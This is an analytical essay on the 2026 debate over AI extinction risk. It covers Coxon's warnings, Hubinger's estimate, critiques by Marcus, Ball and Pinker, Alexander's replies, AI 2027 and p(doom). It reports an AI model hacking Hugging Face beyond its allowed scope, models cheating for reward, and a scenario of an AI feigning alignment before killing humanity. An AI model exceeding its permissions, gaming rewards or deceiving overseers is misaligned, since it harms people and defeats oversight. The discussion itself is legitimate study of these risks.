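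On 10 September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, published the fullest objection, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He first defends Coxon against people who had lied about his career or called him a Democratic operative. He accepts Coxon's account of what many people at the two companies think, and treats Hubinger's reply as corroboration. But he argues that these people may have little expertise about the world outside their technical work, and that the media rarely separate what Coxon can testify to from his speculation.

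Axios argued that it would be reckless not to take insiders seriously, since they see models that companies have not released. That access is a good reason to believe them about what the models can do. But whether a very capable model could kill eight billion people also depends on biology, weapons and how societies respond to an attack, and AI researchers have no particular expertise in these subjects. Neither does Marcus, who thinks people who predict human extinction know nothing about how war works. Soldiers and epidemiologists are the best people to settle whether such an attack could kill everyone.

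Marcus's main objection is that he has never seen a convincing explanation of how everyone would die. He says that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and could not be unplugged, you would still have to show how this leads to the death of every human being. He considers the book by Yudkowsky and Soares the best attempt, but finds its explanation of this step weak.

The chance of extinction depends heavily on this last step, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, a 50% chance that it then has harmful goals, and a 60% chance that people fail to stop it from taking control. The chance of a takeover is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15%. For the chance of extinction to match Hubinger's 10%, two-thirds of takeovers would have to kill everyone. If only one in fifty did, it would be 0.3%.

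So Marcus could accept most of the argument and still reject Hubinger's number. But a 15% chance of permanently losing control of the world would be an existential risk even if nobody died. His objection to the last step applies more to the words "kill all humans" than to the broader worry about losing control. To dismiss that worry, he has to reject an earlier step, and he does say he doesn't believe machines are trying to take over now or will be any time soon.

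The usual reply, that a beginner can't foresee how a chess grandmaster will win, is a decent reason not to rule out extinction. But it helps very little in choosing between a 1% chance and a 10% chance, and someone who publishes the higher figure ought to say something about how they arrived at it. Marcus and Hubinger may also disagree less about dates than they seem to. The full title of Marcus's essay denies that AI will kill everyone "by 2030", and Hubinger did not say it would.

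Lambert thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, though he does want a debate about biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He questions the step that frightens Coxon most, AI that improves itself. In his view, today's models are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, and people still have to build the systems and decide how to use computing power. If AI did 80% of the work of research instantly but the other 20% still took people as long as before, research would go five times faster, which would be a huge change but not an intelligence explosion.

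Lambert admits that many insiders have forecast AI's abilities better than he has. A reader replied that the Hugging Face hack had already shown a loss of control without any self-improvement. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the danger begins only with self-improvement, although hacking a company is far less serious than killing everyone.

### Ball on the media and the industry

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) criticises journalists more than he criticises Coxon. He believes that both Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause human extinction, Coxon pointed to the recent hacking by OpenAI's model. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether he had any other examples. Ball also says that nobody seemed curious about where Hubinger's 10% came from,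 and that the figure looks "plucked out of thin air".

He is right about the interview. A better question would have been which steps have to happen between a model that breaks into a website and one that kills everybody, and which of them Coxon expects within four years.

Ball's complaint about the number is only partly right. People can sensibly give probabilities for events that have never happened, and others can check their accuracy once they have made enough forecasts. But Hubinger published no reasoning and cited no record of past forecasts, so his figure reflects his own worry and is little help in judging the danger.

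Ball also argues that stories about rogue machines shift blame away from companies. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom he cites, points out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The operators could have stopped the model at any time if they had been paying attention.

But OpenAI wasn't paying attention, and that is a large part of what safety researchers worry about. Lambert writes that in some cases the company did not learn of the hacks for weeks. People can't use an off switch in time if they don't know they need it. The reader who replied to him quotes an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood, which found that the AI agents knew that hacking Hugging Face was out of scope, but that this very rarely stopped them. OpenAI was careless, and its model did something the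 company had not asked for. Both facts support the stricter laws that Ball wants, though he wants them mainly because of fraud, deepfakes and child abuse images.

Ball's second essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October, goes further and describes the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. He thinks years of this have trained the public to defer to technologists. On 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball says the real counter-argument is about how the industry frames the subject rather than probabilities.

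The history doesn't fit this very well. Turing and Good described the danger decades before the industry existed, and in 2009 most of the warnings still came from outside AI, while researchers tried to calm people down. Ball himself names Bostrom and Hawking as earlier sources, and neither ran a technology company. Companies may have used the story since. But even if they had invented it, we would still need to argue about probabilities to judge whether it was true.

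### What are people supposed to do about it?

Fortune's AI reporter made the complaint that best fits the research on fear appeals. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, writes that a friend who covers arts and culture messaged her to ask what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". She found no answer in Coxon's posts. He named no project to shut down, no executive who should resign and no law to pass, and he published no emails or screenshots. She concluded that he was more likely to cause anxiety than change.

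She overlooked that Coxon mentioned a temporary ban on improving models, in a post that Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* quotes, and that he asked in television interviews for regulation at home and abroad. But the ban appears halfway through a sentence in the sixth of seven posts, as an example of what might be necessary, and he did not ask readers to do anything about it. Most of them probably saw only the first post, which describes a danger and offers no remedy.

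The missing documents matter less because Coxon objected to a race that both companies conduct in public. He never claimed to have uncovered a secret, and Gizmodo reports that he acknowledged this. Leaked emails could not prove that superintelligence will be dangerous, though they would help to prove negligence.

Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, but paddo notes that Sanders had been drafting it before Coxon resigned.

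### The executives agree, up to a point

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Both men feared AI that improves itself, but Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

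Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call, Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). Musk's support is a little surprising because, according to Huxiu, he had dismissed Coxon's warning as a "psy-op".

paddo thought that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was a reasonable view in mid-September. On 30 November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This probably did cost the company something, though it bought very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

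Amodei also outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading companies, put evaluators inside them and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

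The charge is more plausible for some of these measures than for others. Large companies can afford testing, paperwork and licences more easily than newcomers can. The waiting period would mostly hurt the leading company if rivals could use those months to catch up. If everyone had to wait, the leader would stay ahead, which Anthropic might like. But someone who only wanted to slow the race would also like that rule, so the proposal doesn't show which motive Amodei has.

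Safety advocates suspected almost the opposite, that Anthropic wanted rules too weak to trouble it. In October the press obtained a bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks extinction is a serious danger, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), who explained that the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to put them into a law. Mowshowitz thought it was a bad sign that Anthropic would open with such a bill. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he adds that the bill would have overridden so much state law that passing nothing might have been as good. If Anthropic was trying to capture its regulators, this bill is better evidence of it than the November plan.

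On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026) reported that the organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop a promise to pause on its own if necessary. The centre's newsletter, "AISN #86" (November 2026), reported over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

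The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Max Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long mocked predictions of doom. Like the 2015 open letter, the text could unite people who disagree about the danger. Some could sign because they think Anthropic may kill everyone, and others because they think it is hypocritical for the company to say so and carry on. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but a poor guide to how many of them expect a takeover.

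### Do they mean it?

Coxon's posts revived the theory that talk of extinction is marketing. In May, Emily Bender, one of the researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots", had called such talk part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). On 16 September, Richard Seymour applied the theory to the current wave of warnings in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that when insiders say their product could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment.

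This now looks wrong as an account of what these people privately believe. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he probably would not have accused the company of gambling with people's lives if he were trying to raise their price. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for its most important problem, which is unlikely to have been an attempt at advertising.

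Coxon also reports that insiders are more fearful in private than in public, the opposite of what one would expect if the fear were an act. His account is second-hand and doesn't name the executives involved, so internal messages from before September would be stronger evidence. But Marks's remark that senior staff worry more supports it, and none of Coxon's colleagues is known to have contradicted him.

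Several of the harshest critics have stopped calling the warnings a lie. Marcus and Ball accept that the fear is real. Lambert thinks many people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch and work with a "religious energy". Newport, a computer scientist who doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own, thinks the companies' leaders see themselves as prophets of a new messianic age.

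A milder version of the marketing theory could also be true. A company can employ frightened people and still benefit when investors hear them. Anthropic could have gained from Coxon's resignation without planning it. Showing that people were sincere would not settle whether it did, because that is a question about money and publicity.

Giving up shares does not show that a belief is true either, since people have made greater sacrifices for false ones. In an essay in Huxiu, Duncan accepts that Coxon may be sincere but complains that the people who build these systems and those who evaluate them belong to the same circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. Friends who have discussed extinction for years may agree about it because the arguments are good, or because they have mostly talked to each other. Duncan wants evaluators to declare their conflicts of interest and outsiders to repeat their tests,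 which would be useful whichever explanation is right.

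## Autumn 2026: Pinker and Alexander on whether to speak of doom

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that predictions of doom do harm. His objection would hold even if everyone who makes such predictions is sincere. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who had collected AI researchers' worries in 2015, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, and the two have argued in open letters and essays instead.

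### The case against doomsday talk

In an essay adapted from the book, Pinker writes that people can imagine any number of catastrophes but have limited money, brainpower and anxiety to devote to them. He thinks climate change and nuclear war seem less urgent when they appear on the same list as killer robots. People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can picture it, so they may worry as much about a film plot as about a real hazard.

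He adds that false alarms can cause catastrophes. Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist, and he says this fear set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. In 2003 the US government justified invading Iraq by citing the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons.

These are good examples of how much damage a false alarm can do. But in both cases people feared an enemy and responded by arming or attacking. Fear of AI can lead to a similar response when people conclude that they must build it before a rival does, which is roughly why Musk helped found OpenAI. A false alarm that leads only to safety tests would do much less damage.

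Pinker considers fatalism the greatest danger, because people who think humanity is finished have no reason to make sacrifices for it. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that people should focus on themselves and their loved ones because the outlook was so grim. But the survey can't show that the belief caused the attitude. Almost 80% of all respondents also agreed that we need to transform our way of life to create a better future, so many of the pessimists evidently hadn't given up.

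Zach Freitas-Groff, an admirer of Pinker's earlier work on the decline of violence, replied to him in March 2018 with *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* Freitas-Groff (2018) argued that Pinker's evidence of progress is compatible with a growing risk of rare, enormous disasters. For example, a country can fight fewer wars every decade while building weapons that would make the next war far worse.

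Phil Torres, who studied existential risk, was much harsher in *Salon* in January 2019 and accused Pinker of misusing sources. Pinker had quoted one of them, the writer Eric Zencey, on the "seduction" of apocalyptic thinking. Zencey had told Pinker that being seductive "doesn't make it wrong". Pinker agreed in a letter published in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), and said he had meant only that such thinking was seductive.

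Torres had a stronger complaint about Stuart Russell, whom Pinker had listed among AI researchers who dismiss the threat. Pinker answered that Russell also gave reasons for optimism. But Russell had co-written a 2016 article whose title began "Yes, We Are Worried", so he didn't belong on the list. Later evidence also counts against Pinker's claim that most AI researchers dismissed the threat. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

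### An invitation to a duel

On 20 September 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". He offered to debate Pinker anywhere, with money at stake.

Six days later, Pinker (2026) replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that such debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". They reward clever put-downs, he wrote, and the audience vote depends on who turns up. He thought bets should be about checkable predictions, not about which speaker an audience prefers.

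In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, dated 6 October, Alexander (2026) agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth. He had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable. He wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. Pinker used the phrase as the first heading of his November essay.

Part of this quarrel is about manners, which readers can ignore when judging whether AI is dangerous. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or sharing posts that said, that people fear AI only because they are male, or that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy. Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. That is a good distinction, but he didn't stick to it in 2019, when he wrote that Torres was trying to make a career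 out of warning people about AI. Alexander announced that he would impugn Pinker's honour.

### Safety without doom

Pinker and Alexander agree on more than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in Rand's voice, observes that both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause. Alexander wants limits on computing power, and would favour a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans if alignment research fell short.

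Pinker distinguishes AI safety from predictions of AI doom. He considers safety part of ordinary engineering, and wrote in 2019 that even his food processor has a guard. In his view, people who predict doom imagine an outlandish machine without obvious safeguards and then announce that we need safeguards.

This works for food processors because a manufacturer can learn from an injured customer, but people might not survive the worst failures of AI to learn from them. In his June essay *My AI Opinions*, Alexander describes a "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Making companies pay for harm would be no use after that. He sees a 50% chance of a "warning shot" before then, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. Smaller failures could also teach people something,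 so Pinker's approach doesn't depend entirely on a warning shot.

Alexander thinks there would be a 50% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity if companies did only as much safety work as normal business incentives encourage. He puts the chance at 20% given the work they do now. These estimates aren't fatalistic, because anyone who believes them has a good reason to work on safety. Pinker's worry about fatalism applies better to people who hear only that AI will probably kill them.

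Pinker reports Alexander's probability of extinction as between one in five and one in three. The lower figure is the 20% from June, which assumes that AI reaches the point of no return, and the higher one comes from a 2023 essay. Neither includes other ways Alexander thinks things could go permanently wrong, such as a dictatorship backed by AI. If AI does not cause extinction, he sees a 30% chance of such an outcome. His total for existential risk is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%, on the same assumption as the 20%.

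### How much can intelligence do?

Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He describes an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he needs nothing more philosophical than that. He argues that if later versions keep improving, they will eventually pass human intelligence, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of it. He adds that mental abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and the AI models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting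 politics.

Alexander also has the better forecasting record here. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and Alexander by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 failed to count the trophies on a table after someone added a third to the first two. Alexander predicted that larger models would get this right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do it. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't infer that someone alive at breakfast and dinner must also have been alive at lunch, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially.

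Still, Pinker is right that intelligence can't replace experiments. A brilliant machine would have to test a new drug on patients, and some of them would take months to respond. The writer Richard Hanania has argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, which led to his correspondence with Pinker in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. If Hanania is right, a machine twice as clever as a person might be much less than twice as powerful.

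Alexander acknowledges that new technology requires tinkering, and he sees only a 50% chance that superintelligence capable of a century of technological progress in a year would arrive within ten years of AGI. On this point, he and Pinker seem to disagree more about speed than about principle.

### What would a machine want?

Pinker thinks that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him saying that they "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that humans have both traits because they evolved that way, but a designed machine could be intelligent without wanting to dominate.

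He also rejects the other version of the danger, in which a machine does harm while pursuing a goal we gave it. He thinks it requires people to be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and the AI to be clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what we meant.

This is a good objection to the fear of a machine that misunderstands its instructions. But a machine could understand us perfectly well and still pursue something else, as an embezzler knows what the employer wants but steals anyway. Alexander worries about this case. He thinks values like ours are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and points out that many current models cheat to get a reward in training. He also mentions, as evidence on Pinker's side, that language models "seem surprisingly friendly and non-plotting" and that training them to be good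 in some ways may make them good in others.

As for testing, OpenAI took weeks to notice some of the hacks its model carried out in 2026, so people can be careless even when a danger is widely discussed. Alexander still expects people to be slow to hand over important and dangerous systems, and he is closer to Pinker on this than the tone of his letter suggests.

*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) makes a better objection to the standard argument than anything about alpha males. It disputes the claim that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek power. Arepo, who isn't an expert but spent a few hundred hours reading about the subject, thinks the claim is too unclear to predict anything and comes from a tradition of armchair predictions that mostly failed. If so, the way to find out what goals AI systems will have is to study existing systems. AI could still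 be dangerous, but we couldn't use the standard argument to tell whether it is.

### The story in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) begins with one of the forecast's endings, in which an AI pretends to be aligned, cures most diseases and covers the prairies with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

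This story is specific enough for critics to check. Gary Marcus complained that nobody explains how everyone would die, and *AI 2027* offers an explanation that epidemiologists can critique. Pinker thinks a machine that needs our chips and electricity would not get rid of us. In the story, the AI has its own factories before it kills anyone, so critics can ask how long those factories would take to build.

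But a detailed story can also seem much more likely than it is. If a story needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). Pinker made a broader version of this complaint when he described the arguments for existential risk as one dubious assumption after another (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). If one step in a doomsday scenario fails, disaster could still happen another way, so extinction isn't necessarily as unlikely as this particular story.

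The date is a bigger problem. Pinker, writing in late November, notes that the authors' most likely year, 2027, was about six weeks away. Readers could easily think the authors expected everyone to die that year, but it was their most likely year for AGI. In the passage he quotes, people die in 2030.

The authors have explained that 2027 was their modal year when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The mode is the most likely year, while the median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 16% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and smaller chances after that. The mode is 2027, even though the forecaster sees an 84% chance that AGI will come later. The median is 2030, when the total passes 50%.

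In June, Alexander himself estimated that AGI would arrive later than the title suggests. In the scenario he thinks most likely, it arrives in 2031. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| What Alexander is estimating | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AGI arrives | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| How long after AGI the point of no return comes | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |

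A story needs a date, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice. Putting that year in the title was a mistake, because people who never open the document see it without the odds. If 2028 begins without AGI, many of them will call it a false alarm, even though AI 2027 gave a later date better than even odds.

If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, people should change their minds only a little. A reader might start by trusting Alexander, who gives a 25% chance of AGI by then, exactly as much as a sceptic who gives 1%. If AGI hasn't arrived, the reader should put about 57% of their trust in the sceptic and 43% in Alexander (0.99 to 0.75). If it has, Alexander should get 96% (0.25 to 0.01).

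In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Even several quiet years would count mostly against the claims about speed and extent. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development eventually could accept that the timeline in *AI 2027* was much too early.

### Can you give extinction a probability?

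"P(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI kills everyone, became widely known through Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) treats p(doom) as a made-up number that spares people from thinking through a complicated question. Shendruk (2026) complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that it sounds scientific but has no data behind it, though she misreports Hubinger's decade as ending in 2030.

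A probability can describe how strongly someone believes something, even when there are no past cases to count, as with extinction by AI. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance should be willing to pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens.

Pinker relies on this kind of probability himself. He shows how high Alexander's estimate is by comparing it with Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination, and links to a betting market. That nomination will happen only once, so its probability isn't a past frequency either. The market price is more trustworthy than Alexander's number because traders lose money when they are wrong, whereas nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

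Forecasters can show that their probabilities are reliable by answering many questions that get settled. About a fifth of the events they call 20% likely should happen. But someone who is good at forecasting next year's elections may be bad at forecasting AI in 2040, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. The public's estimates also change enormously with the wording of the question. Pinker is right to distrust precise figures here, but Alexander doesn't claim much precision and calls his estimate for the point of no return "hand-wavey".

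Breaking the question into steps can help show where people disagree, but it doesn't remove the guesswork. Suppose four safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, and a disaster happens only if all of them fail. The chance of disaster is about 6% (0.5⁴) if they fail independently, but 50% if a shared weakness means they always fail together. So the answer may depend mostly on how correlated the failures are, which is especially hard to estimate.

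Some critics also say that nobody can test predictions of doom. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work on automating jobs with AI, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there isn't even a standard argument to answer. The objection about testing is partly fair, since nobody would survive to confirm a prediction of extinction. But Alexander has also made predictions that people can check, including a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. Pinker said he wanted bets of this kind, and he could offer his own odds on them.

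Avoiding numbers has its own problems. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what they had meant by the phrase, which they had all agreed to, their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance. "AI could kill us all" is even vaguer, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million can say it honestly.

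An example from the mathematician Timothy Gowers shows both the use and the limits of such numbers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is right, but nobody could tell whether the mathematicians' work had lowered the chance by that much, or at all.

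A rough estimate can be good enough for a decision. Whether the chance is one in five or one in three makes little difference to whether governments should require safety tests, because either would be alarming, but a chance of one in a million would justify very different policies. People who refuse to give a number still have to decide how much effort the danger deserves, which requires some judgment of how likely it is.

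Pinker was still questioning these estimates on 27 November, when he appeared on the podcast of Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*. Yet nine days earlier he had signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe, alongside people who think AI may well kill everyone. Alexander is also hard to classify, since he describes himself as more optimistic about alignment than most people who think about AI safety. Both want AI regulated, though they would be on opposite sides if the public were sorted into "doomers" and "sceptics".
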